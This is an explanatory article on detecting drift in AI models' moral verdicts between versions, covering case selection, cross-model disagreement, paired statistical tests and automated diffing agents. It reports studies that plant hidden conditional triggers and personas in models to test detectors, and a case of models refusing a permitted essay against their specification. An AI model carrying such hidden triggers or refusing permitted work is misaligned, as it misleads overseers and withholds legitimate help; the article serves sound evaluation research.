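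1. Pick a case at random.
2. Add the case that is farthest from everything picked so far.
3. Repeat until the next case would be closer than a chosen distance to one already picked.

Suppose four cases lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 1.2, and the chosen distance is 0.4. Starting from 0, the procedure adds 1.2 and then 0.7, which is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour. The case at 0.1 is too close to the first one, so the procedure stops without adding it.

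With this distance, about 300,000 of the 410,000 scenarios survived, but many are still similar. In one pair the researchers cite, both users have an offer to help run a start-up for 70 to 80 hours a week, a son and a daughter who want more of their time, and a father who was always at work. The researchers estimate that at least 150,000 scenarios differ in topic or in the opinion the user expresses. Like paraphrases, similar scenarios provide less evidence than their number suggests, so a tester should group them before calculating a margin of error.

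The method is useful for drift testing mainly because it keeps unusual cases. If a set has 10,000 cases about offices and one about a henhouse, the henhouse case is far from all the others, so the procedure will pick it early. It will also keep a garbled case for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a weighted version, which multiplies distances by the disagreement score to favour contested scenarios. The unweighted version is safer for drift testing, because a model's next version may change its judgment on a case where today's models all agree.

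### Disagreement in place of a verdict

Like inconsistent answers from one model, incompatible verdicts from two models can't both be right. Machine-learning researchers have used this idea since the 1990s in a method called "query by committee", in which several models judge unlabelled examples and people label the ones the models disagree on. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, disagreement with a second model identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. When a moral question has no single right answer, disagreement still shows that the models' training did not lead them to the same verdict.

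Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement pointed to a real problem by using OpenAI's model specification, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Three judge models read the whole specification and rated responses from five OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response counted as a failure if most judges chose either of the last two. The researchers rated 1,000 scenarios of each of three kinds:

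| Scenarios | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When the researchers sorted scenarios more finely by disagreement among the five, the share on which all five failed rose from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most, even though more varied answers should be more likely to include an acceptable one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that in many of these cases the specification contradicts itself. For example, it tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information, so they have no fully compliant answer to a risky question from someone who may be a researcher.

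The rise is persuasive, but the 9.7% depends heavily on the judges. Any two of them agreed on only 68 to 77% of responses. If one judge's objection is enough to count a response as a failure, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. Some of the rise could also occur because responses to difficult questions are harder to judge.

### Blind spots that models share

Disagreement between models can't reveal a fault they all share. In one example Zhang and colleagues found, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusals violated the models' specification, which tells them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, but the disagreement score was low because all five refused.

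Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how the size of such a blind spot depends on the models. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept the same false statement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false statements and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false statement 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, that rises to 9.8%. Gorbett and colleagues reduced the correlation to roughly 0.26 in one analysis by pairing models from different families, but this would lower the shared error rate only to 8.2%. In their measurements, mixing families lowered the rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9%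 with another. A committee of models from several companies therefore protects less against shared errors than one might expect.

Other studies found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so using better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

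Those questions have right answers, while moral questions about animals have no agreed ones, but there is evidence that models tend to judge them similarly. The 17 models tested in *Speciesism in AI* recognised 86% of the statements as prejudiced against animals but called only 34% morally wrong. They called 28% of the statements about meat wrong and 49% of those about fur, and judgments were similar across model families. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet called 30% of the statements wrong and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 19%. A filter that keeps only the cases that split a committee of models could therefore discard many cases about animals, even though successive versions of one model differ on them.

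Naphade and colleagues used a filter of this kind on their grid. Three judge models, one of which had also written the dilemmas, gave the probability of choosing each action, and the researchers kept a dilemma if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the judges exceeded 0.2. This measure is the uncertainty of the judges' average answer minus the average of their individual uncertainties. For example, if two judges give the first action a 90% chance and the third gives it 10%, the divergence is about 0.33, so the filter keeps the dilemma. It drops a dilemma when all three judges give each action 50%, because the divergence is then 0 even though each judge is as uncertain as possible. The filter kept only 196 of the 750 dilemmas.

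That was reasonable for the researchers, who wanted controversial dilemmas. A drift tester should keep all 750 and use disagreement only to decide which cases to repeat more often or give to human readers first.

### Cases built from conflicting rules

Another way to generate dilemmas is to start from conflicting rules. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *C-VARC*, collected 257,609 short rules of conduct and sorted them under 12 core values and 50 narrower ones, based on China's official "core socialist values". They used one program to find pairs of rules similar enough in meaning to concern the same situation, and a second to select pairs more than 80% likely to contradict each other, which left 80,901 pairs. Qwen2.5-72B then wrote five dilemmas for each pair, 404,505 in total.

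Concrete rules seem to produce more varied scenarios than value labels alone. Wu and colleagues generated 1,200 scenarios each way, and the average distance between scenarios for the same value was 0.78 with rules and 0.71 without. In a later set of 5,000 questions, the average similarity between a question and its nearest neighbour was 0.70 with rules and 0.87 without, where 1 means identical embeddings.

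The researchers gave 10,998 of the dilemmas to 17 models, and at least two models chose differently on 7,191 of them, or 65%. Such splits are easy to get with 17 models, because one dissenting model is enough. If each model independently departed from the usual choice just 6% of the time, for any reason including noise, 65% of the dilemmas would show a split. The similarity requirement may also remove some conflicts that matter for drift. "Keep food affordable" and "do not make animals suffer" are about different subjects, so the first filter could reject the pair before it was turned into a story about hens.

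Starting from values has trade-offs. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) derives 12 pairs from a psychological theory that places ten basic human values in a circle, with opposed values on opposite sides. Every pair is a real conflict, which drawing pairs at random from 3,307 values can't guarantee, but with only 12 pairs, the model that writes the stories has to supply most of the detail. For *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a model turned 158 value concepts into everyday scenarios and wrote a first-person dilemma for a main character in each. People then checked the results. Because the model wrote as many scenarios as it could for each concept, the 10,000 final cases cover topics unevenly, with 12.4% concerning human rights, 3.2% environmental protection and 1.9% health.

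None of *D2VBench*'s 16 themes is about animals, though animals appear in the stories. In one, a dealer must decide whether to stop selling pesticides that have wiped out the life in a river and poisoned villagers. Version B could consider only the villagers and still give the same answer as A.

### The values a model leaves out

The subjects a generator omits probably depend on the values it tends to draw on, and there is evidence that these are few. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons that people and ten language models gave for their judgments of 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. A classifier extracted the values mentioned, and the researchers grouped them into 60. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while the people's ten most common made up 35.2%. The two lists had nine values in common, but the models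 relied on them much more. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of the people's.

Part of the gap is unsurprising, since the comments came from thousands of people and the models' answers from ten systems. Those models are also old now. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more favourable to newer ones. On 100 cases, its eleven models listed 5,748 considerations that the human lists lacked, while the human lists had 2,542 that the models' lacked. But about 45% of the models' additions were matters of practical wisdom. People more often supplied general duties and consequences specific to the case. The crowding of the hens is such a consequence, so a model can list many considerations and still miss the one a tester needs.

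Russo and colleagues studied how models justify verdicts, not how they write cases. But if a generator chose values in the same proportions, and picked the two sides of each dilemma independently, both sides would come from outside its ten most frequent values only 3% of the time (0.184²). With the human proportions, the figure would be 42% (0.648²). The model's 3% would include every conflict between two of the remaining 50 values, such as animal suffering and affordable food. Many of those conflicts would not appear at all in a set of 1,000 cases.

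Asking for more cases would mostly produce more about autonomy and care. Naming values in the prompt helps somewhat. When Russo and colleagues gave models sets of values that people had used on similar topics, the diversity of values in the models' answers rose by 13.1%. Zhang and colleagues' random draws go further, because the generator doesn't influence which values it gets. But their list of 3,307 values is also biased, as they acknowledge, because it came from conversations with Claude and favours the values Claude expresses most. If few users asked about farming that week, the list would contain little about it.

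### An axis for who is affected

Naphade and colleagues' grid has no category for animals. Its relationship axis offers only people, and although the work domain could in principle produce a story about a farm, nothing in the grid requires one. Adding an axis for the affected party solves this:

| Axis | Categories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Values in conflict | honesty or kindness; rules or mercy; loyalty or the public good; freedom or protection; saving money or preventing suffering; keeping a promise or helping in an emergency | 6 |
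| Affected party | a child; an adult; a patient; a community; future people; pets; farmed animals; wild animals | 8 |
| Relationship to whoever benefits | stranger; relative; customer; rival; dependant | 5 |
| Domain | medicine; business; law; home; technology | 5 |
| Stakes | minor; serious; irreversible | 3 |

The grid has 6 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 3,600 combinations, of which 450 concern farmed animals. If one user question in 200 concerned animals, a random sample of 3,600 questions would include about 18. The original hen case combines saving money versus preventing suffering, farmed animals, customers, business and minor stakes. The tester doesn't have to think of hens or cages, because the model supplies them when writing about farmed animals in a business. The tester can drop combinations that make little sense, such as a lie told to wild animals out of kindness.

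Some evidence suggests that whether models consider animals depends on the prompt. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents will pay to avoid killing animals. Six models that reasoned before acting killed fewer animals when their instructions mentioned morality, while two that did not reason killed nearly as many as they could with or without the mention. Although the test covers how agents act and not which cases a generator writes, it is a reason to name animals in the generator's prompt.

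The cases also need a filter that fits the new axis. If the smaller cages would spread disease to the neighbours, for example, B can condemn them without considering the hens. A judge model can therefore check whether the action in each of the 450 cases would leave anyone other than the animals worse off. If so, the generator has to rewrite the story so that only the animals would be worse off.

The tester still has to list the affected parties, but listing the kinds of beings an action can affect is easier than listing every moral question about them. The list can still have gaps. The table above has no category for the dead, so it would produce few cases about broken promises to them or the treatment of their remains. Asking several people and several models what is missing would probably catch that omission. The tester can also use a search guided by the models' replies to look for subjects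 outside the grid, and use statistics to estimate roughly how much remains unseen.

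## Comparing two versions on the same cases

The generated cases come without verdicts, but the tester can use version A's verdicts as a baseline. In a paired comparison, the tester gives every case to both A and B in the same format and studies the cases on which their verdicts differ. If A calls the smaller cages "wrong" and B calls them "permissible", the tester can record a change without deciding which verdict is right. The comparison can also catch consistent drift, because B's verdicts about hens differ from A's even though B's pass every consistency check.

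Software testers call the underlying idea differential testing. William McKeeman described it in 1998 while working at Digital Equipment Corporation on compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. To test compilers this way, a tester uses a program to generate random code, compiles the same code with several compilers, and runs the compiled versions. If one version prints 7 and the others print 8, at least one compiler has a fault, and nobody had to work out beforehand what the code should print.

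An engineer can then check the programming language's definition to see which compiler is wrong. A moral tester has no such document, so A's verdicts can be used to measure change but not to decide which verdict is better. A single disagreement is also weaker evidence of a fault. Two sound compilers should agree on every well-defined program, but a language model sometimes gives different verdicts on the same case, and developers want an update to change some answers. The tester therefore has to look for a pattern across many changes, starting with their direction.

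### Which way the verdicts moved

In the worked example for the noise floor, A and B gave different verdicts on 90 of 1,000 cases. Suppose the full counts are as follows.

| | B: permissible | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A: permissible | 430 | 65 |
| A: wrong | 25 | 480 |

Of the 90 changes, 65 go from "permissible" to "wrong" and 25 go the other way. Noise alone would produce a roughly even split. If an unchanged model answers "wrong" to a case with probability p, the chance that it answers "permissible" and then "wrong" is (1 − p)p, the same as the chance of the reverse. This holds for every case, whatever its p, so if all 90 changes were noise, about 45 would go each way, with a standard deviation of √90 / 2 ≈ 4.7. The observed 65 is 4.2 standard deviations above 45.

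McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, puts the same comparison into one number:

(65 − 25)² / (65 + 25) = 1,600 / 90 ≈ 17.8

With an unchanged model, this number exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and reaches 17.8 about once in 40,000 comparisons. Pairing the verdicts by case makes the change detectable. A labeled 505 acts wrong and B labeled 545, and a tester who compared only those totals, as if they came from different sets of cases, would find a gap of 1.8 standard errors and call it insignificant. The paired calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so a tester with several wordings of each situation should use the bootstrap on whole situations instead.

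McNemar's test detects only net movement. If B had reversed 45 verdicts in each direction, the result would be 0, even if every reversal were real. The comparison with the noise floor would still show more changes than noise would explain, so the tester needs both. If the models can also decline to judge, there are three possible verdicts and three pairs of verdicts to check. Bowker's test (1948) extends McNemar's by calculating the same fraction for each pair and adding them up. Without it, the tester could miss a version that had changed only by declining more often.

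Noise and drift look very different in a study of AI systems as reviewers of scientific papers. Reviewing isn't a moral task, but here too the models have to judge before anyone knows the right decision. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave twenty models submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, while human reviewers were still considering them. Each model rated papers from 1 to 4, and Guo counted 3 or 4 as acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, accepted 10%. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected. On 60 papers, the change from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen moved 32 verdicts down and none up.

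Guo also ran the same models twice on a smaller sample of 24 papers. Each Opus version changed one verdict. Flash changed five, two up and three down, and Hydrogen changed three, one up and two down. These numbers are small, but they are what we would expect from noise.

To test whether an unusual prompt had caused the gap between the two Opus versions, Guo varied the prompt on the 24 papers, where the original gap was 68 points. The gap was 74 points without a sentence warning that most submissions fail, 79 when the models were told that about 30% of papers are accepted, and 43 when a single line replaced the client program's long set of standing instructions. The drift is real, but its size depends on the prompt, so a tester who reports one figure should say which prompt produced it.

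The same sample shows why the old version's verdicts should not be the standard. Human reviewers gave an accepting score in 31% of their reviews of these papers, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for Opus 5.5. Judging by the older model's verdicts would make the update look severely damaging, though the newer model's acceptance rate was closer to the human rate.

Much of the change was in each version's threshold for acceptance. Guo asked the models to place every paper in a percentile of all submissions. On 57 further papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, while their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 and 0.94, so the order had changed too, though less. In a moral test, it helps to ask both versions to rate how wrong each act is as well as to give a verdict. If B rates every act a little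 less harshly but keeps them in the same order, its threshold has moved. If only the hen cases move down the order, the change is specific to those cases.

### Breaking the changes down by subject

The 65 and 25 in the example suggest that B has become slightly stricter. Sorting the cases by subject might give a different picture:

| Subject | Cases | Permissible to wrong | Wrong to permissible |
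|---|---|---|---|
| Lying and promises | 240 | 21 | 4 |
| Medicine and consent | 220 | 18 | 3 |
| Money and property | 260 | 14 | 3 |
| Family and friends | 268 | 12 | 3 |
| Animals | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 65 | 25 |

B is stricter on four subjects and reversed every verdict on the fifth. Those 12 reversals add only 1.2 percentage points to the overall rate of change. If they had been the only real change in the update, the overall comparison would probably have missed them, since the smallest drift it could reliably detect was 2.3 points.

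With so few changes, McNemar's formula is inaccurate, so the tester should calculate the chance directly, as with coin tosses. If noise is equally likely to push a verdict either way, the chance that all 12 changes go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)¹² = 1/2,048, or about 0.05%. Because the tester looked at five subjects, any of which might have produced a surprise, a cautious correction multiplies this by five, to about 0.24%, which is still strong evidence.

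The same arithmetic gives the minimum number of cases for each subject. If five verdicts change, all five will move in the same direction by chance 6.25% of the time. That misses the usual 5% threshold, so a subject needs at least six cases. With eight subjects and the cautious correction, the minimum is nine. A random sample of 1,000 user questions might contain only five about animals, and B could reverse all five without producing a significant result. A grid with an axis for the affected party avoids this problem and also fixes the subject of each case before anyone sees the verdicts.

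Reading through the 90 changed cases is still a sensible way to find a theme nobody had listed, but the cases that suggested the theme can't also serve as evidence for it. To test the theme, the tester has to generate new cases on it and give them to both versions.

Each subject needs its own noise floor as well. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues had six chatbots rate how wrong the acts in 90 short stories were. Each chatbot rated every story five times within five hours. The stories came from a standard psychological set covering harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disobedience, violations of liberty and degrading behaviour. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable ratings, GPT-4 scored 0.84 for degrading behaviour and 0.40 for disobedience. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.60 for degrading behaviour and 0.05 for disloyalty. Part of the difference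 may be an artefact, because this kind of score is low whenever a model rates all the acts in a group about equally. Still, a few changed verdicts from Gemini about disloyalty would have been little evidence of drift, while the same number about degrading behaviour would have been worth checking.

### How much released versions differ

Comparisons of successive model releases have become fairly common, but few are paired tests of moral verdicts. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) audited three generations each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Each of the 12 models answered 200 questions from each of five tests, under three prompt templates. The tests cover belief in common misconceptions, two kinds of social bias, recognition of toxic text, and refusal of harmless requests.

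From one generation to the next, a score moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points. If the underlying rates had not changed, chance would have produced an average movement of about 2.2 points. The newer model scored lower in 19 of the 40 comparisons. The result held when the researchers left out any one test or any one line of models. It also did not depend on changes in model size, since scores moved by an average of 7.7 points between models of equal size.

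Some of the largest changes in score may have come from the test format. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the score on misconceptions fell from 51.3% to 24.7%, which is surprising for a newer model. One of the three templates prompted the model to reason, and the last option letter in its reply counted as the answer, but every reply was limited to 64 tokens. If the newer model wrote longer replies, it might have reached the limit before answering. The versions compared are also full generations with new training data, so a routine update probably changes less.

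Fan and colleagues kept only the total for each test, not the individual answers, which rules out a paired analysis. For example, Mistral's score on misconceptions fell only from 51.2% to 50.0% between the second and third generations, but its result could have changed on anywhere from about 1% to nearly 99% of the questions. The researchers have since changed their software to store every answer.

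Naser's 2026 study is closer to the subject of moral drift and traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models, according to Kaplan's survey of earlier work. The survey also covers Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They at least measured how often answers from the same version disagreed (2.8% and 7.0% of the time). According to Kaplan, none of these studies states the smallest change it could reliably detect. This omission weakens any finding of stability more than it weakens a finding of large change.

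*“Turning right”?* (2025) reports more than 3,000 runs of several ChatGPT versions on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a left-right and an authoritarian-libertarian axis. Newer versions stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant but moved significantly to the right within it. A tester who recorded only the quadrant would have seen no drift. Similarly, a tester who records only a model's usual verdict would miss a fall from 95% to 60% in its confidence that an act is wrong, because the usual verdict would still be "wrong".

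Replacing a model with a larger one may itself shift the moral judgments. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' judgments of 116 short moral stories with those of a representative sample of Americans. For every provider, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. The paper compares model sizes more than successive versions, but many updates change both.

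### Finding the stage that caused the change

A developer can run the paired comparison within a single update by saving a copy of the model after each stage of training. If the verdicts on animals change between two neighbouring copies, the stage between them caused the change. Bhatia and colleagues did this for opinions on 11 topics. Each copy answered every question five times, and the researchers averaged the results for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%.

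Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the shift in the models' stances, as the fast early changes on immigration suggested, and the models largely adopted the stance of their training examples. In WildChat, 72.3% of the examples related to the topics were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive, and each dataset moved the models in the corresponding direction.

The next stage was preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to prefer one response in each pair over the other. Bhatia and colleagues tried three common algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO, on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of such pairs. The probability of a supportive answer changed as follows.

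| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The researchers call these changes minimal, which seems too generous. The rise of 0.27 on climate change is larger than the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration, and a developer would surely want to know about it. Their description is more accurate for abortion, and this difference is another reason to report each topic separately.

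They attribute the weak effect to the usual preference datasets, in which the preferred and rejected responses tend to take the same stance and differ mostly in style. To test this, they built 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing response, and trained models to prefer the supportive one. On immigration, DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Preference training can therefore change a model's values considerably when the pairs differ in values. A developer could classify the stances in new training data before using it, and prepare more cases on any topic where the data is heavily skewed toward one side.

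When only the finished versions are available, swapping their intermediate work can narrow down the cause of a difference between them. Guo removed the scores from critiques written by the two Opus versions and had each version rate both sets. On 79 papers, the acceptance rates of the original reviews differed by 51 percentage points. Replacing the earlier version's critiques with the later version's lowered acceptance by 35 points, averaged over the two raters, and the drop was also 35 points when a model from another company rated them. So most of the change had happened before either model chose a score. After Guo rewrote both sets in a neutral style, the later version's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier version's.

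A similar exchange should work for the hens. The tester asks A to list the relevant considerations, removes any hint of a verdict and gives the list to B. If B now answers "wrong", it still gives weight to the hens' distress when the prompt mentions it but no longer raises it unprompted. If B still answers "permissible", the update has changed how it weighs the distress. The two faults may call for different repairs, and the second is harder to work around with a prompt.

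### Small steps that add up

Most developers would compare each version with the one before it. Suppose they accept an update if the share of acts that the model calls wrong moves by no more than 3 percentage points, and each update lowers it by 2. Every update passes, but after 12 of them the share has fallen by 24 points. If each change of 2 points went up or down at random, the typical total after 12 updates would be only 2 × √12 ≈ 7 points. The risk of a large drift going unnoticed therefore depends on whether successive updates tend to move the share in the same direction.

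Changes from one version to the next sometimes accumulate. On Guo's sample of 24 papers, the five Opus versions released between February and September 2026 accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%. Comparing the last version only with its predecessor would have shown a difference of 5 points, about one paper, and missed a fall of about 70 points since February. Across the three companies' models, six of eleven steps between generations lowered acceptance by 25 to 71 points, and no step raised it by more than 12. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) traces the GPT, Qwen and Llama families over several years, beginning with GPT-2 from 2019, and also describes values shifting cumulatively in particular directions.

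Comparing each new version with a fixed reference version reveals accumulated change but can miss changes that cancel out. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, Qwen's score on a test of social bias rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0% over three generations. The first and third generations differ by 2.3 points, although each step moved the score by more than 20. It is best to compare a new version with both its predecessor and a fixed reference.

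The version whose moral judgments people have examined most thoroughly is a better fixed reference than the oldest one, because the comparison won't reveal any fault that the reference shares with the new version. Over time, the comparison will also show more and more changes that the developer made on purpose. The tester can record the changes that people have reviewed and accepted, along with the cases that showed them, then set those aside and concentrate on the rest. Replacing the reference after every approved update would be simpler, but it would bring back the original problem.

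The reference version also has to remain available. A developer can keep its parameters, but a customer who uses the model through a provider loses access when the provider retires it. The customer can ask each case 20 times before then and store the answers, which gives a usable estimate of how often the old version answered "wrong". But stored answers cover only the cases the customer had at the time. If the customer first thinks of a case about caged hens a year later, they can't find out what the retired version would have answered.

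## Automated search for differences the set missed

A paired comparison reveals changes only on the cases it includes. If the grid of generated cases did not vary the affected party, 1,000 comparisons could miss B's indifference to hens. In an automated search, an auditor agent chooses each new case based on the replies so far. The agent is a language model that writes questions for other models and reads their replies.

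Suppose the agent starts with a general instruction to look at businesses that save money in ways that harm others, and asks A and B each question five times. Both versions condemn a landlord who puts off mending the heating. The agent then asks about a dairy that takes calves from their mothers a day earlier to save on labour, and A answers "wrong" five times while B answers "permissible" five times. The agent guesses that B has become lenient towards farms. It tests this guess by asking about a fruit grower who underpays his pickers, and both versions condemn him. So it guesses instead that B ignores animal suffering, and asks about a pet shop that crams rabbits into small hutches. B answers "permissible" again. A few more new cases, including some about hens, would test the second guess properly.

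### What a search can aim for

Without settled verdicts, the agent can't search for wrong answers, so it needs another goal. It can look for inconsistency, such as a rewording that changes one model's verdict. This search tends to find quirks of wording and borderline cases, where a small change is enough to flip the verdict. It would lead the agent away from the hens, because B's view of them is perfectly consistent.

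Disagreement between versions is a better goal for finding drift, and it can point to real problems, as it did in the scenarios Zhang and colleagues generated. But an agent will usually find the most frequent difference first, and that difference may be trivial.

Novelty is a third possible goal. Like k-center selection, it turns up both neglected subjects and garbled cases. A new case gives no evidence about drift until both versions have answered it, so it makes sense to use novelty to choose the next subject and disagreement between the versions to decide whether to stay on it.

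### Google DeepMind's diffing agents

In 2026 the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind published an informal study of what it calls diffing agents, which search for differences between two models. Each agent starts from a seed prompt and has up to ten turns. It can send its own prompts to both models and request up to five replies at a time from each. The team instructs it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, to try to disprove its own hypotheses, and to state what differs and when. It then reports a difference or says that it found none. The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, each time from a different seed prompt.

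Five replies from each version can reveal only a drastic change on a single prompt. If five of the ten replies are "wrong", identical models would have a 2/252 chance, or 0.8%, of all five coming from the same version. But suppose an update cut the probability of "wrong" from 90% to 50%. The difference between the two sets of replies would then be significant at the usual 5% level only about 12% of the time. The agent has to find the same pattern on several prompts before it can report anything with confidence.

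When both models were the same, the agents seldom reported a difference. The team also planted changes by giving one model a hidden instruction that applied only under one condition, for example to reply in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agents often identified these changes, at least in part, but they were better at identifying the new behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In one test the condition was a spelling mistake in the prompt, and none of the 50 seeds contained one. One run of that test reported an unrelated difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?".

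For subtler planted changes, such as replies about 10% longer, an agent that could question both models almost always did better than one that could question only the altered model. In one test, the altered model switched its style of code indentation whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both models noticed the change in indentation but not that mentions of animals triggered it. The agent with only the altered model reported that the model named all its fictional dogs and cats "Barnaby". That may well have been true, but the agent couldn't tell whether the habit was new without access to the original model.

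Missing the condition would matter a good deal for moral drift, because "permissible" is often the correct answer and the condition is most of what is wrong with B. If an agent stopped after the calves and reported that B was lenient towards farms, it would have found a real change but described it wrongly, and the developer might then fix the wrong thing.

None of the agents' runs found the intended change in a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman, for instance when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. The agents instead reported that the altered model wrote shorter replies, used less formatting and was less likely to mention being an AI, and spot checks supported several of these findings. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to side effects of the altered model's training, which were easier to notice than the intended effect.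 The failure still matters, because ordinary updates also have conspicuous side effects, which may obscure a moral change.

### Why the search has to be directed

The team also compared real models, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting findings for each of three pairs. None of the nine findings is a difference in moral verdicts. Seven concern style, coding or competence. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne". The other two concern refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide-helpline details when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

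This doesn't show that the models' moral views were the same. A change in formatting can appear in almost every reply, while a change of view about hens appears only when someone raises the subject, and an agent can stop once it has validated one difference. The team had also asked for seeds that covered a spread of ordinary requests, and none of the 50 asks how anyone should treat an animal. One asks how long to boil an egg, and four mention animals: a request for pet hedgehog names, a question about the moral of the tortoise and the hare, a puzzle about getting a wolf and a goat across a river, and a seed containing the note "saw a dog".

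A tester can direct the search by starting each run from a different part of the grid of moral cases and telling the agent to report only differences in which acts a version condemns or which considerations it weighs. Having another model rewrite the verdicts and reasons in a uniform style before the agent sees them would probably also help, because length and layout then couldn't distract it. However, the instructions reintroduce the tester's own blind spots, so in some runs the agent should be free to choose any moral subject.

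### Summarising differences over fixed prompts

A simpler method gives both models the same prompts and has a language model summarise how the replies differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat. One model noted the differences between each pair of replies, a program grouped similar notes, and a model turned each group into a hypothesis. The researchers then tested the hypotheses on 500 further prompts, using two measures:

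frequency = prompts where the hypothesis applies / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it picks the right model / prompts where it applies

One test compared a small Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the copy gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts), so anyone ranking the differences by frequency could easily have missed it. Two revisions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed mainly in presentation. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's.

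Kempf and colleagues also tried a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features. It had similar accuracy and frequency but gave more literal descriptions. For example, it gave "more pipe and hyphen characters" where the first method gave "more tables". More abstract descriptions are more useful for moral drift because the tester wants to know which consideration has lost weight.

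Both methods missed the gender assumption in the altered Gemma model. The researchers later found that the model had never stated the assumption in response to their prompts, few of which gave it an opportunity to. A diffing agent could have asked about wedding clothes, but its instructions gave it no reason to.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed prompts with stricter statistics. A language model reads some of the replies to a group of related prompts and proposes a difference. A second model scores replies to other prompts from the group, with no label showing which version produced them, and a correction for the number of hypotheses limits the expected share of false ones to 5%. To test the method, the researchers gave a Gemini model 36 different personas through hidden instructions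 and ran the comparison four times for each. All 144 runs recovered the persona from prompts about other subjects, and on average 65% of those groups of prompts revealed it. These personas were fairly easy to detect because the researchers had picked ones that show up in open-ended writing.

The method also reported no spurious differences when there was no change or the change lay outside the subjects of the prompts. It would therefore report no differences for B if none of the prompts involved animals.

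Google DeepMind expects that separating the search for a hypothesis from its validation would substantially reduce false alarms. Once an agent has proposed that version B ignores animal suffering, another model could write 100 new cases on which the two versions should disagree if the hypothesis is right, and 100 on which they should agree. A third model could classify the replies without being told which version produced each one.

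### Amplifying what the update changed

Some changes are so rare that neither method is likely to meet them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to make them more common. Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible next token a score, known as a logit. The method takes the scores from before and after an update and exaggerates the change:

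amplified score = after + α(after − before)

Here α sets the strength of the amplification. A program picks the next token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, recalculates both models' scores, and repeats.

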